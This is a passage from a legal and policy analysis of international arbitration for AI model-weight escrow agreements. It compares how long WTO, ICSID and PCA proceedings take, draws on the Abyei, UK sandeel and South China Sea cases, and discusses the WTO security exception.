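| WTO panel (Hoekman and colleagues) | 623 disputes, counting each pair of states separately | Establishment to circulation of report | Mean 17.1 | 9 |
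| WTO appeal (Hoekman and colleagues) | Appeals in the 595 disputes | Notice of appeal to report | Mean 4.3 | 2–3 |
| WTO compliance panel (Hoekman and colleagues) | Compliance cases in the 595 disputes | Request to report | Mean 13.2 | 3 |

The two months for WTO consultations are a minimum, since a complainant may ask for a panel after sixty days but often prefers to keep talking. The other WTO time limits are targets, and panels take almost twice as long as their limit on average.

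### Where the time goes

ICSID broke down the length of 63 cases that ended in an award between January 2015 and June 2017. As De Luca and colleagues report, forming the tribunal took an average of 258 days after registration, and the first procedural session followed 71 days later. Where the tribunal heard all the issues together, the written arguments took 581 days, and the award came 414 days after the last submission. Such a case lasted 1,382 days. More than half of that time, 743 days, went to forming the tribunal, waiting for the first session and waiting for the award, and for most of those 743 days neither side was presenting its case.

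An escrow agreement can remove the delay of forming a tribunal by naming the decision-makers in advance. Choosing quicker rules alone helps less. Doe Rodríguez puts the time from request to full tribunal at about 263 days at ICSID and 120 to 150 days under the UN's UNCITRAL arbitration rules. Forming the tribunal takes around three months even in the International Chamber of Commerce's expedited procedure, which usually has a single arbitrator, according to Mondaq's *A Faster Path to Resolution*.

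The wait for the final award depends more on arbitrators' schedules than on the difficulty of writing it, since many arbitrators sit on several cases at once. ICSID's 2022 rules set a limit of 240 days after the last submission. That limit would have shortened the earlier average by almost six months, but it is still far too long for a beneficiary that has lost access.

Objections to jurisdiction are harder to plan for. A provider state might argue that the agreement excludes national security measures, or that the tribunal may not examine its export controls. The tribunal can decide such an objection first or hear it together with the merits. In ICSID's sample, cases with a separate jurisdiction stage averaged 749 days if they ended there and 1,893 if they went on to the merits. Cases in which everything was heard together averaged 1,382 days, so a separate stage saved 633 days when the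 objection succeeded and added 511 when it failed. By these averages, a separate stage saves time only if the objection has at least a 45% chance of ending the case. This figure is rough because tribunals don't choose at random which cases to split, but it is a reason not to hold a separate stage for an objection that looks weak.

Parties also delay proceedings. De Luca and colleagues note that respondent states have strong incentives to prolong a case, and that challenges to arbitrators take about four months on average. A provider state that has cut off access would have the same incentives.

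WTO panels are slow for different reasons. Before its report is circulated, a panel sends the parties an interim report, receives their comments, issues a final report and has it translated (Cato Institute, 2019). *Busier than ever* (2018) attributes the unusually long delays from 2015 onwards, especially those after panellists were appointed, to a heavy caseload. *The Timing of Panel Reports* (2018), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, notes that panels must aim to report within three months in urgent cases, and that the rule specifically mentions perishable goods. Model weights are perishable in much the same sense, but even three months is about five times as long as the June suspension.

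An award may not end the dispute either. The losing party in an ICSID case can ask a separate committee to annul the award, and in the Oslo database those committees took 697 days on average to decide. If the committee annuls the award, either party can submit the dispute to a new tribunal. The French company Vivendi and its Argentine subsidiary brought a case against Argentina in 1997 that led to an award in 2000, a partial annulment in 2002, a second award in 2007 and a second annulment decision in 2010.

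### Why the averages mislead

About a third of concluded ICSID arbitrations end in settlement or discontinuance. The share varies a lot from year to year. It was 37% in the year to June 2026 and 21% the year before, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026). Some averages include these cases and others leave them out. In the Oslo database, settled cases lasted 793 days on average, while cases that claimants won on the merits lasted 1,515 days, longer than cases they lost. A beneficiary with a strong claim against a provider that refuses to settle can therefore expect to wait just over four years, rather than the average of three and a half years for all cases in the database.

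A few very long cases pull the mean up. Allen & Overy found a mean of 5.5 years for decisions published after June 2017, up from 4 years before, while the median rose only from 3.7 years to 4.1. In ICSID's own figures, 8% of cases finished within about a year and 15% took more than six years. ICSID counts from registration, so its figures leave out the time between the request and registration, which Doe Rodríguez estimates at about 83 days.

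An escrow dispute could well be quicker than the average case. It would concern one agreement and events over a short period, and nobody would have to calculate damages, which often takes up a large part of an investment case. But secret evidence and a provider with a strong incentive to stall would slow it down.

How long a dispute takes can depend more on the forum than on the subject. When Australia required plain packaging for cigarettes, tobacco companies and several governments challenged the law in three forums, which considered different legal questions. Australia's highest court ruled in less than a year. An investor-state tribunal took more than four years just to decide that it had no jurisdiction over Philip Morris's claim. At the WTO, 2,276 days passed between the earliest request for consultations and the panel report.

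Some international proceedings are much faster than the averages suggest. Ecuador's PCA case against the United States over the meaning of an investment treaty took fifteen months, though the tribunal never reached the merits. At the Court of Justice of the European Union, the average case in 2017 took 16.4 months, but urgent answers to questions from national courts took 2.9 months. That court has permanent judges and an urgent procedure, which most arbitral tribunals lack. It is also easier to answer a single legal question quickly than to establish that a government secretly degraded an AI service.

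The figures in the table cover the time to a ruling but not the time the loser then takes to comply. WTO members that lose get a further period to change their laws, on average 9.7 months if the parties agree on it and 11.5 if an arbitrator sets it. If they still disagree about whether the loser has complied, another panel takes 13.2 months. Ecuador won its case against the European Union's banana import rules and received permission to retaliate, yet the EU did not change the rules until 2011, and Ecuador never received compensation for the lost trade. With an escrow, the losing state doesn't have to do anything, because the custodian already holds the weights and can hand them over within hours of a ruling it accepts.

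### What delay costs when the asset ages

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated how fast the best available models are improving. Its capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If a copy is *a* days old when the cutoff begins and the ruling takes *T* days, the copy will be behind the best models by roughly

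*gap* = 14 × (*a* + *T*) / 365 points

A brand-new copy would fall behind by 0.7 points in 18 days, about the length of the June suspension. That is too little to notice, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5's score is more than six points wide. In 90 days the gap would be 3.5 points, the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro of December 2025 and its GPT-5.4 Pro of the following March. The gap would reach 20 points over the length of an average WTO panel and 56 points over four years, far more than the 36 points that separate GPT-4, released in March 2023, from Fable 5.

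A beneficiary also has to compare the escrowed copy with what it can get for free. Kimi K3, the Chinese model with public weights, scored 157.3 in July 2026, about five points, or four to five months of progress, behind Fable 5. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the average lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier at seven months. If public models keep following at that distance, a new copy placed in escrow on the day of the cutoff would be no better than a free download after roughly half a year. None of the proceedings in the table, at their average length, would deliver the weights before then. The beneficiary might still prefer the escrowed copy, for instance because it doesn't trust Chinese models or has built its software around the American one.

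The four-year figure is much less reliable than the 90-day one. Epoch AI fitted its trend to 13 record-setting models released over 21 months, so a four-year projection covers more than twice as long a period as the data. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the rate was 6 points a year, and at that pace the four-year gap would be 24 points. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setting model at the start of 2027, less than seven months beyond the fitted data, already runs from 166 to 176.

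The scale is also arbitrary. As Globaïa explains, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and refits the rest as new results come in, so older scores can shift by a few points. A gap of 56 points does not mean a model is 56% less useful. A hospital that uses the model to summarise records may find an old copy good enough, even if a network defender would not.

Regular updates reduce *a* but not *T*. If the developer deposits its best model every 90 days, the copy will be 45 days old on average when a cutoff begins. Its age will add 1.7 points to the gap on average, and at most 3.5. With a ruling in 90 days, the total gap would be between 3.5 and 7 points. With a ruling after four years, it would be at least 56, because a provider that cuts off access will probably stop making deposits too.

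The agreement could require the provider to continue making deposits while the claim is pending. If the provider complied, the gap would stay below about 3.5 points however long the case took, though the beneficiary would still have no access in the meantime. If the provider refused, the custodian could report the missed deposit the same day, and the beneficiary could prove that breach far more easily than a slow or degraded service.

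## Arbitration at the Permanent Court of Arbitration

States that arbitrate at the PCA can change nearly all of its time limits by agreement, so an escrow case need not take the 45 months typical of the PCA's law of the sea disputes. In 2025 a tribunal ruled on a British fishing ban 185 days after the European Union requested arbitration. That is still almost ten times as long as the suspension of June 2026. Most of the measures that would speed up an escrow case have to be in place before anyone loses access.

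States set up the PCA in 1899. It consists of a secretariat called the International Bureau, a Secretary-General who runs it, and a list of possible arbitrators nominated by member states. It has no judges of its own, so the parties form a new tribunal for each dispute and may choose people who are not on the list. As the registry, the Bureau handles the documents, holds the money for fees and arranges the hearings. The Secretary-General can act as appointing authority and name an arbitrator when the parties disagree or one of them refuses to choose. The power to appoint matters more for an escrow than the registry work, because a provider state that has just cut off access has a strong reason not to choose anyone.

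### From notice to award

The PCA offers several sets of rules. The 2012 set, printed in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Arbitration Rules* (2025), allows states and private parties to take part in the same case. Arbitration requires consent, which two states can give in advance with a single clause in their escrow agreement. That clause counts as a separate agreement, so a provider can't escape arbitration by declaring the rest of the treaty void. A tribunal can add a third party only if that party has also agreed to the clause. The custodian and the developer should therefore sign it too, since the tribunal will want the developer's logs.

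The case begins on the day the respondent receives the notice of arbitration. Notice by e-mail is valid only if sent to an address that the respondent has designated or the tribunal has authorised, so the agreement should list an e-mail address for each state. The respondent has 30 days to answer, but the tribunal can be formed without an answer.

Under the default rules for three arbitrators, each side names one. If the beneficiary names its arbitrator in the notice, the provider has 30 days to name another, after which the beneficiary can ask the Secretary-General to make the appointment. The two arbitrators then have 30 days to agree on a presiding arbitrator. If they can't, the Secretary-General normally sends both states a list of at least three names, and each has 15 days to strike out any it objects to. A provider that does nothing therefore delays the beneficiary by at least 30 days,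 and a deadlock over the presiding arbitrator brings the delay to at least 75 days.

Either side can also challenge an arbitrator if there are justifiable doubts about the arbitrator's independence. The Secretary-General decides contested challenges and has no deadline. A challenge does not automatically pause the case, though a tribunal may hesitate to hold a hearing while one member's position is uncertain. If an arbitrator stops taking part, the others can continue without them.

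The tribunal can order interim measures once it has been formed. The state requesting a measure must show that damages could not adequately repair the harm it faces, that this harm substantially outweighs the harm the measure would cause the other side, and that it has a reasonable chance of winning the case. The tribunal can relax these conditions for an order to preserve evidence, so a beneficiary could probably get the developer's logs protected. It would have little chance of obtaining the weights this way, because their release is irreversible.

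Hearings are private unless the parties agree otherwise, which suits a dispute about security. But each party may examine any document that a tribunal-appointed expert relied on. That would prevent a security-cleared adviser from reading the provider's secret file and reporting only the conclusions, unless the escrow agreement excluded the rule.

If the provider never answers, the case continues. The tribunal can't treat silence as an admission, but the burden of proof doesn't change, and an absent provider will struggle to show that a shutdown was a legitimate safety fix.

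The arbitrators decide by majority, and their award is final and binding. The PCA has no appeal stage, though a court at the place of arbitration may be able to set an award aside. The parties can agree to give up that recourse as far as local law allows.

Since the parties may modify the rules, an escrow agreement could shorten every period in this table. The terms in the last column are only examples.

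| Step | Default under the 2012 rules | Possible term in an escrow agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the notice | 30 days | 3 days |
| Number of arbitrators | 30 days to agree, otherwise three | Fixed at three |
| Provider's choice of arbitrator | 30 days after notice of the beneficiary's choice | No choice needed, because the agreement already names the arbitrators |
| Choice of presiding arbitrator | 30 days, then 15 days to strike names from a list | Named in the agreement, with substitutes |
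| Challenge to an arbitrator | 30 days to bring it, up to 30 more to take it to the Secretary-General | 2 days to bring it, 3 days to decide it |
| Each written submission | Normally no more than 45 days | 5 days |
| Award | No deadline | A fixed number of days after the notice |
| Request to interpret or correct the award | 30 days to ask, 45 days to answer | Unchanged, but release does not wait for the answer |

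However much the states shorten the procedure, the tribunal must still treat both sides equally and give each a reasonable opportunity to present its case. A provider given three days to answer will complain that it had no such opportunity, though its complaint is weaker if it agreed to that deadline.

### Abyei

Abyei is an oil-producing area between Sudan and what is now South Sudan. The 2005 agreement that ended Sudan's civil war left Abyei's boundaries to a commission of experts, whose decision was meant to be final. The Enough Project reports that the government in Khartoum refused to accept the commission's report. The government and the southern movement, the SPLM/A, signed an agreement to arbitrate on 7 July 2008, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

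The parties to the Abyei arbitration asked the tribunal whether the experts had exceeded their mandate. If so, the tribunal would draw the boundaries itself. Otherwise the experts' boundaries would stand, so either answer would settle where Abyei lay.

The American Society of International Law's *Abyei Arbitration* describes how the tribunal was formed. Each side appointed two arbitrators, and those four proposed five candidates for the presiding seat. Between them, the parties struck out all five, so the Secretary-General appointed the French lawyer Pierre-Marie Dupuy. Both sides filed their written arguments simultaneously, in three rounds between December 2008 and late February 2009. The hearing ended on 23 April. The arbitration agreement gave the tribunal 90 days after that, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2009) is dated 22 July, the ninetieth day. The process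 took 380 days from the signing of the agreement.

The case moved that quickly largely because both sides wanted a ruling enough to sign an arbitration agreement for this one dispute, with the question and timetable already fixed. A provider state that has just cut off access would be very unlikely to sign such an agreement, so the escrow agreement has to include one from the start.

Both sides declared on the day of the award that they accepted it, according to Agenzia Fides' *Agreement reached on Abyei area disputed by north and south Sudan*. The tribunal had upheld some of the experts' boundaries and replaced others. But the two sides had to cooperate to mark the new line on the ground, and *Boundary Demarcation*, from the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix, rates progress in 2009 as minimal. The referendum on whether the area would join the south, planned for January 2011,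 never took place under the peace agreement, and Sudan's army seized the town of Abyei that May.

### The sandeel case

In March 2024 Britain closed English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds eat and Danish boats catch for fishmeal and oil. The EU challenged the closure under its post-Brexit trade agreement with Britain. Wolters Kluwer's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* describes the case as the first to use the agreement's arbitration procedure. The agreement supplied the rules, and the PCA served only as registry.

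Under the agreement's *Dispute Settlement and Horizontal Provisions*, the two sides have ten days to consult about who should sit on the tribunal. If they don't agree, each has five days to appoint an arbitrator from its own list. If one side doesn't appoint anyone, the complaining side draws a name by lot from that side's list within another five days. It can choose the chair by lot too. A draw is quicker than the PCA's default procedure because nobody has to weigh the candidates or wait for objections.

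This method needs a list of arbitrators. The Partnership Council (2022), the joint body that oversees the trade agreement, did not establish one until December 2022, nearly two years after the agreement began to apply. If an escrow agreement had no such list, a party could easily stall the arbitration.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Case No. 2024-45 Ruling* gives the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the tribunal was complete |
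|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | EU requests consultations | |
| 25 October 2024 | EU requests arbitration | |
| 18 November 2024 | Tribunal complete | 0 |
| 9 December 2024 | EU's written submission | 21 |
| 9 January 2025 | UK's written submission | 52 |
| 28–30 January 2025 | Hearing | 71–73 |
| 10 February 2025 | Last written comments | 84 |
| 27 March 2025 | Interim report to both sides | 129 |
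| 28 April 2025 | Ruling | 161 |

Consultations and the wait before the EU requested arbitration took up 192 of the 377 days between the EU's first step and the ruling. The trade agreement ends consultations after 30 days unless both sides agree to continue, so the EU could have asked for a tribunal months earlier. Almost half the time between the tribunal's formation and the ruling came after the parties had finished their arguments. Showing them an interim report and considering their comments took 32 days. An escrow agreement could leave out that stage, at the risk that an obvious mistake would remain in the award.

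The same rules have an urgent track that halves the tribunal's deadlines, so a ruling is normally due within 65 days and at the latest within 80. Urgent consultations take up to 20 days, and choosing the arbitrators takes about 20 more. A beneficiary that started this procedure on 13 June 2026 could have expected a ruling around 26 September, almost three months after Fable 5 came back.

The outcome is less encouraging than the timetable. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025), the tribunal rejected the EU's claims about scientific advice and discrimination, and upheld the closure of Scottish waters. It ruled against Britain only because ministers had failed to consider proportionality when they closed English waters. In its *Response to arbitration tribunal final report*, the UK Government called this a procedural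 error and denied any legal duty to reopen those waters.

Britain then made the decision again. Advice published by the UK Government (2025) shows that ministers chose on 19 May to keep English waters closed to sandeel fishing, then gave themselves until 25 June to consider whether a new fishing arrangement with the EU changed anything, and decided that it did not. The European Commission's *Implementation and application of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the Commission examined the new decision and chose not to ask the tribunal to review it. Britain had formally carried out the ruling within two months, but EU boats still could not catch sandeels in English waters.

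An escrow agreement could easily produce the same result. Suppose it required the tribunal to decide whether the provider state had restricted access for proportionate reasons and after a proper process. The June 2026 order, which went through no interagency review, might well have failed that test. Washington could then have held the review, reissued the order with a longer explanation and claimed to have complied. A finding that officials reasoned badly would not release the asset, which is what the beneficiary needs.

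### Ruling without the respondent

On 22 January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China over the South China Sea, with the PCA as registry. China refused to take part, but the case went ahead because both states had accepted compulsory arbitration when they joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed the arbitrator China would have chosen and the three the parties would normally have chosen together.

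The tribunal still had to satisfy itself that it had jurisdiction and that the Philippine claims were sound in fact and law. It treated China's published position paper as an objection to jurisdiction, ruled on jurisdiction separately in October 2015, and appointed its own experts on subjects such as coral reefs and navigation. The final award came on 12 July 2016, almost three and a half years after the case began, despite China's absence. The Philippines also paid China's share of the deposits for the tribunal's costs. Under the PCA's 2012 rules, a tribunal may suspend or end a case if nobody pays a missing share, so an escrow agreement should have both states pay in advance.

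The Philippines won on most points. China declared the award null and void and has never accepted it. The tribunal held, for instance, that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen from their traditional fishing at Scarborough Shoal, and Chinese coast guard ships have repeatedly blocked Philippine boats there since.

A provider state could refuse to accept an award, as China did, but its refusal would matter much less. China controlled the disputed waters, and the Philippines could not move China's ships. In an escrow, the provider has already handed over a copy of the weights, so if the custodian obeys the award, the beneficiary gets them whether or not the provider accepts the ruling. This advantage is unusual, since in a land dispute like Abyei, a custodian would have made a difference only if it could have held the land.

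The provider would still have ways to resist. It could threaten the custodian with sanctions or ask a court in the custodian's country to block the transfer. It could also have deposited a damaged or incomplete file years earlier. The custodian therefore has to test each deposit by running the model when it arrives. If the beneficiary rents its AI chips from companies in the provider state, the provider can cut those off too.

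The losing party would also present the custodian with some version of China's main legal argument, that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and its award was therefore void. A cautious custodian might hesitate over it for months. To spare the custodian that question, the agreement should define a valid award by facts the custodian can check without a lawyer, such as the signatures of at least two of the three named arbitrators and delivery by the PCA's International Bureau.

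### What the states have to agree beforehand

The tribunal should be asked a narrow yes-or-no question, with a consequence attached to each answer. For an escrow, the question could be whether an official measure of the provider state denied the promised service for longer than the grace period, without a legitimate change that explains the denial. The custodian would release the weights if the answer is yes and keep them otherwise. A narrow question does let the loser argue that the decision went beyond it, as Khartoum did when it accused the boundary experts of exceeding their mandate. The agreement should therefore make the tribunal's ruling on the scope of its own mandate final, and the custodian should act on the tribunal's answer alone.

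Naming three arbitrators in the agreement saves the most time, but by the time a dispute arises some may have died, fallen ill or become too busy, and one may have gone to work for an AI company. Naming them publicly also gives both governments years to court or pressure them. It might be better to list nine people acceptable to both states and have the PCA draw three by lot on the day of the claim. The states would have to pay the nine a retainer to stay available and ask them every year to confirm that they have no conflict of interest. If too few of the nine can serve, the Secretary-General should fill the gap within two days, without circulating a list for objections.

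Fixed deadlines seem to work, since the Abyei tribunal ruled on the last permitted day and the sandeel tribunal used nearly all its time at both stages. Shorter deadlines would probably have brought earlier rulings, but only up to a point, because the parties in the sandeel case needed 84 days to present their arguments and Britain alone filed 293 exhibits. With a stored baseline and daily sealed logs, an escrow tribunal might decide a case about a complete shutdown in 30 days, though neither of these tribunals came close to that speed. A case about a suspected switch to a slightly weaker model would take longer, because the experts would disagree about the statistics. A PCA tribunal is therefore a good choice for the final decision on the weights, but too slow to decide whether the beneficiary gets temporary access this week.

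The 2012 rules also allow a tribunal to extend any deadline, including one the parties agreed, after asking for their views. If two states write "30 days" into their agreement and adopt the rules unchanged, the tribunal could extend that to 300, so they should remove or cap this power. The trade agreement between Britain and the EU has a cap, which forbids a ruling more than 160 days after the tribunal is complete "under any circumstances". The sandeel ruling came on day 161, because day 160 was a Sunday. Britain set about complying anyway, but a provider about to lose control of its best model might argue that a late award is invalid, so the agreement should state that it remains valid.

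## Investor-state arbitration and WTO dispute settlement

A PCA tribunal can hear an escrow dispute only if both states have consented. Many states already belong to two other systems for complaints about a government's economic measures, ICSID arbitration for foreign investors and WTO dispute settlement. Neither would get the weights to a beneficiary state, because ICSID does not take cases between two states and a WTO panel can only recommend that the losing government change its measure. The drafters of an escrow agreement can still learn from both, mainly from ICSID's timetable and the WTO's trouble with governments that plead national security.

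### Who can sue at ICSID

Article 25 of the ICSID Convention, which appears in ICSID's *Jurisdiction of the Centre*, limits the Centre to legal disputes that arise directly out of an investment and are between a member state and a national of another member state. A beneficiary state therefore can't bring a dispute with another government there, even if both agree to arbitrate, because according to ICSID's official commentary "consent alone will not suffice".

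A company from the beneficiary state might try to sue in its government's place. It would need an investment and the provider state's written consent, which usually comes from an investment treaty. Tribunals often look for a contribution that lasts some time and carries risk, and a bank's one-year subscription to Fable 5, for example, looks much more like an ordinary purchase. A foreign shareholder in the developer has a better claim to be an investor, but it would be suing over lost profits, and damages would not restore anyone's access to the model.

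The more plausible ICSID case is one in which the developer accuses the beneficiary state of expropriating its property after the custodian releases the weights. The developer would have to show that it had invested in that state, which might be difficult if it had no offices or data centres there. Once the developer and the beneficiary had consented to ICSID arbitration, Article 27 would stop the provider state from bringing an international claim over the same dispute, unless the beneficiary failed to comply with the award. One release could still lead to two cases, one between the states and another over compensation. The escrow agreement should fix the developer's compensation in advance and have the developer waive other claims.

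Two states can copy ICSID's procedure into their own agreement and ask another institution, such as the PCA, to run the case. An "ICSID-style" interstate tribunal would mean only this. The states should also copy the convention's rules that neither side can withdraw its consent alone and that consent to arbitration excludes other remedies unless the parties say otherwise. The custodian could invoke the second rule if the provider went to its own courts first. The states can't copy the duty of ICSID's members to enforce its awards, because that duty comes from the convention itself.

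### The expedited timetable

ICSID's 2022 rules added an expedited procedure for parties that expressly choose it, which they can do before a dispute arises. ICSID's *Expedited Arbitration* gives the length of the whole case as 470 to 530 days from registration, roughly a third of the average for an ordinary case. The legal website International Arbitration lists the limits for the written arguments.

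| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Choose between one arbitrator and three | 30 days, otherwise one |
| Appoint a sole arbitrator, or one for each side | 20 days |
| Arbitrator accepts | 10 days |
| First session, normally online | 30 days after the tribunal is complete |
| Opening arguments | 60 days for each side |
| Replies | 40 days for each side |
| Hearing | 60 days after the last reply |
| Award | 120 days after the hearing |

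The steps after the tribunal is complete add up to 410 days, leaving 60 to 120 days to form it. If ICSID had registered such a case on 13 June 2026, the award would have been due in autumn 2027.

An escrow tribunal would need much shorter time limits than those in ICSID's expedited procedure, but the procedure's method of appointing a sole arbitrator is worth copying unchanged. If the parties can't agree on an arbitrator, ICSID sends them five names. Each side ranks all five, and the candidate with the best combined ranking is appointed, with ICSID breaking any tie. Neither side can remove a candidate, which avoids what happened in the Abyei case, where the two sides struck out all five candidates for the presiding seat. The expedited procedure also requires the tribunal to hear objections to its jurisdiction together with the merits, so a provider can't obtain a separate stage for an objection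 that is likely to fail.

Other parts of the procedure fit an AI dispute badly. It excludes the ordinary rules on tribunal-appointed experts and site visits, which saves time in a contract dispute. But arbitrators deciding whether a developer quietly substituted a weaker model would have to rely on the parties' opposing statisticians. Either party can also ask the tribunal to abandon the expedited track. The tribunal must then consider how complex the issues are, and a provider accused of degrading a service would argue that they are complex. A challenge to an arbitrator can also suspend the case. Two states borrowing this procedure should restore the rule on tribunal-appointed experts, bar requests to leave the expedited track, and let the case continue during a challenge.

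### Interim measures and annulment

An ICSID tribunal can recommend provisional measures while a case is pending. Mondaq's *ICSID Member States Approve Amended 2022 Arbitration Rules* describes the current Rule 47 as longer and clearer than the old one. A party may ask for measures to prevent imminent harm, maintain or restore the status quo, or preserve evidence. The tribunal considers whether the measure is urgent and necessary and how it would affect each side. Restoring the status quo could mean switching the AI service back on or having the custodian provide temporary access.

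ICSID has no emergency arbitrator, so nobody can grant interim measures until the tribunal exists, which takes at least two months even on the expedited track. The ICSID Convention also lets tribunals only "recommend" such measures. Tribunals have generally treated their recommendations as binding, but a custodian shouldn't have to know that case law. An escrow agreement should give the tribunal power to "order" interim measures and require the custodian to follow them.

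The losing side can ask an annulment committee to review the award only on narrow grounds: an improperly formed tribunal, a manifest excess of power, corruption, a serious breach of a fundamental rule of procedure, or a failure to give reasons. The committee does not review whether the tribunal got the facts right. Mayer Brown's *Updated ICSID Arbitration Rules enter into force in July 2022* (2022) notes that if an application for annulment also requests a stay, enforcement stops automatically. The stay lasts until the committee rules on the request, when it can extend the stay for the rest of the case.

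A stay on an award of money mostly delays payment, and interest can make up for the delay. Model weights, however, go out of date during a stay. But without a stay, annulment would be useless to the provider, because the beneficiary would already have a copy. Two states could keep annulment review but shorten it, perhaps allowing five days to apply and twenty days for a committee named in advance to decide. ICSID's expedited annulment procedure allows 60 days after the hearing for the decision alone. During the review, the beneficiary could use the model on the custodian's computers.

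### How a WTO case proceeds

WTO cases are between governments, so a beneficiary state could bring one itself if it and the respondent state were both members. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure. The complaining state first asks for consultations. If these fail, it can ask for a panel, normally of three people, which hears both sides and writes a report. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat, adopts the report unless a party appeals or all the members present, including the winner, agree to reject it.

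| Stage | Ordinary limit | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations before a panel request | 60 days | 20 days |
| Panel's work, until the parties receive its report | 6 months | 3 months |
| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | No separate limit, but every effort to go faster |
| Period to comply | Up to 15 months as a guideline | No separate limit |
| Panel on whether the loser has complied | 90 days | No separate limit |

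The respondent can also delay the panel by objecting to the first request for it. The members must set up the panel at the next meeting where the request is on the agenda, unless they all agree not to. On 24 November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The two governments had held consultations two months earlier.

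In an urgent AI case, consultations would take 20 days, getting past one objection about 30, choosing the panel up to 30 and the report about 90. Members can't consider adopting the report until 20 days after all of them have received it, which brings the total to about 190 days. WTO panels seldom meet their targets, but if everyone had met every one, a complaint made on 13 June 2026 might have produced an adopted ruling around 20 December.

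### Which obligation a cutoff would break

Using a model over the internet is most naturally a service supplied from one country into another, so the first WTO agreement to consider is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Each member lists the services it has opened to foreign suppliers, and the American list includes computer services. These commitments protect foreign companies that want to sell in the United States, such as a Canadian software firm looking for customers in Ohio, so they would not help a Canadian hospital that wants to buy from an American firm. The agreement's rule against favouring one foreign country over another likewise applies to how a member treats foreign services and suppliers, and GATS contains no general ban on export restrictions.

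A claim could still arise indirectly. In June 2026, Washington cleared a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. If that list left out a foreign-owned security company but included its American competitors, the company's home state could argue that the United States had treated a foreign supplier worse than domestic ones. Winning would protect the company's American business but wouldn't restore the home government's access.

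The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, is much stricter about exports. Article XI forbids most export bans and quotas, so a ban on selling AI chips abroad would probably breach it unless an exception applied. It is unsettled whether Article XI covers model weights sent as a file, because WTO members have never agreed whether digital products are goods or services. Before the June suspension, customers were sending prompts and reading replies, which is even harder to describe as trade in goods.

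A WTO panel also cannot enforce the promise of access in the escrow agreement. Panels apply a fixed list of trade agreements and may not add to the obligations in them. A provider could therefore break the escrow agreement without breaching WTO law.

### Why a finding of breach does not release the weights

When a panel finds a breach, it recommends that the losing member bring its measure into line with the agreement. It may suggest how, but the member can choose another way. The ruling is addressed to a government. A custodian holding weights in a third country is not a party to the case, and the panel cannot instruct it.

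The remedy is also prospective, so a panel has little left to recommend if the provider has already lifted its restriction. In the Inflation Reduction Act case, over American tax credits for clean energy, China also challenged a tax credit for electric cars but dropped those claims after the United States ended the credit (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). A complaint about the June 2026 controls would have met the same obstacle on 30 June, when the United States withdrew them. A provider could therefore cut off access for three weeks every year without a panel ever ordering anything that helped the beneficiary.

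Two states could agree that the escrow custodian will release the weights if a WTO panel finds that the provider's restriction breached GATS. If the clause required an adopted report, the provider could prevent release by appealing, since the WTO currently has nobody to hear appeals. The states could avoid this by having the clause take effect when the panel's report is circulated. Either version would still use the wrong test, because a cutoff that is lawful under GATS can leave the beneficiary with no service.

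### The security exception

A provider that lost on the trade rules would plead national security. In nearly the same words, GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV bis allow a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations. In GATS, these are the supply of services to provision a military establishment, matters relating to nuclear materials, and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Both articles also let a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests, so a panel may never see the intelligence behind an export control.

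Governments disagree about how much the words "which it considers" leave to the state invoking the exception. The words clearly let that state decide whether its action is necessary. The United States maintains that the state also decides whether one of the three situations exists, because a single clause runs from "which it considers" to the end of each item on the list. On that reading, a panel can only record that a member has invoked the exception.

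The panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) rejected that reading. Russia had restricted road and rail transit through its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel reasoned that a list of permitted situations would have no effect if each state could declare itself to be in one. It also relied on the 1947 negotiating record, in which an American delegate warned against an exception broad enough to let countries adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

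The panel therefore decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Ordinary political or economic quarrels were not enough. In an emergency, a state may choose which security interests to protect, but it must act in good faith and describe those interests clearly, explaining them more fully the further the emergency is from armed conflict. The measure must also not be so remote from the emergency that a protective purpose is implausible. Russia met this test because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency and border restrictions were a plausible response.

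In December 2022, four panels applied similar reasoning and ruled against the United States in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The cases challenged the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that the United States had imposed in 2018. The panels held that worldwide overcapacity in those industries was not serious enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings, saying the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions, and appealed the next month. The appeals left the four reports without legal force, whereas WTO members had adopted the Russian report.

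An ally challenging the June 2026 order would have had a harder case than the steel producers. Washington feared that Chinese and Russian military intelligence would use the models, and it could have described its relations with those countries as an emergency. A panel might have accepted that, though the ally would have objected that the emergency didn't involve it. The rest of the test is lenient. Cutting off every foreigner to stop a few is crude, but it isn't an implausible precaution when the company can't reliably check nationality. Washington could therefore have lost the argument over who decides whether an emergency exists and still won the case. The item on military services looks less promising for Washington, because most of the customers who lost access had no connection to any military.

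A cutoff meant to extract a concession in tariff talks would be different, because the 2019 panel said that a state may not relabel its trade interests as security interests. But that motive would be difficult to prove when the provider may keep its files secret.

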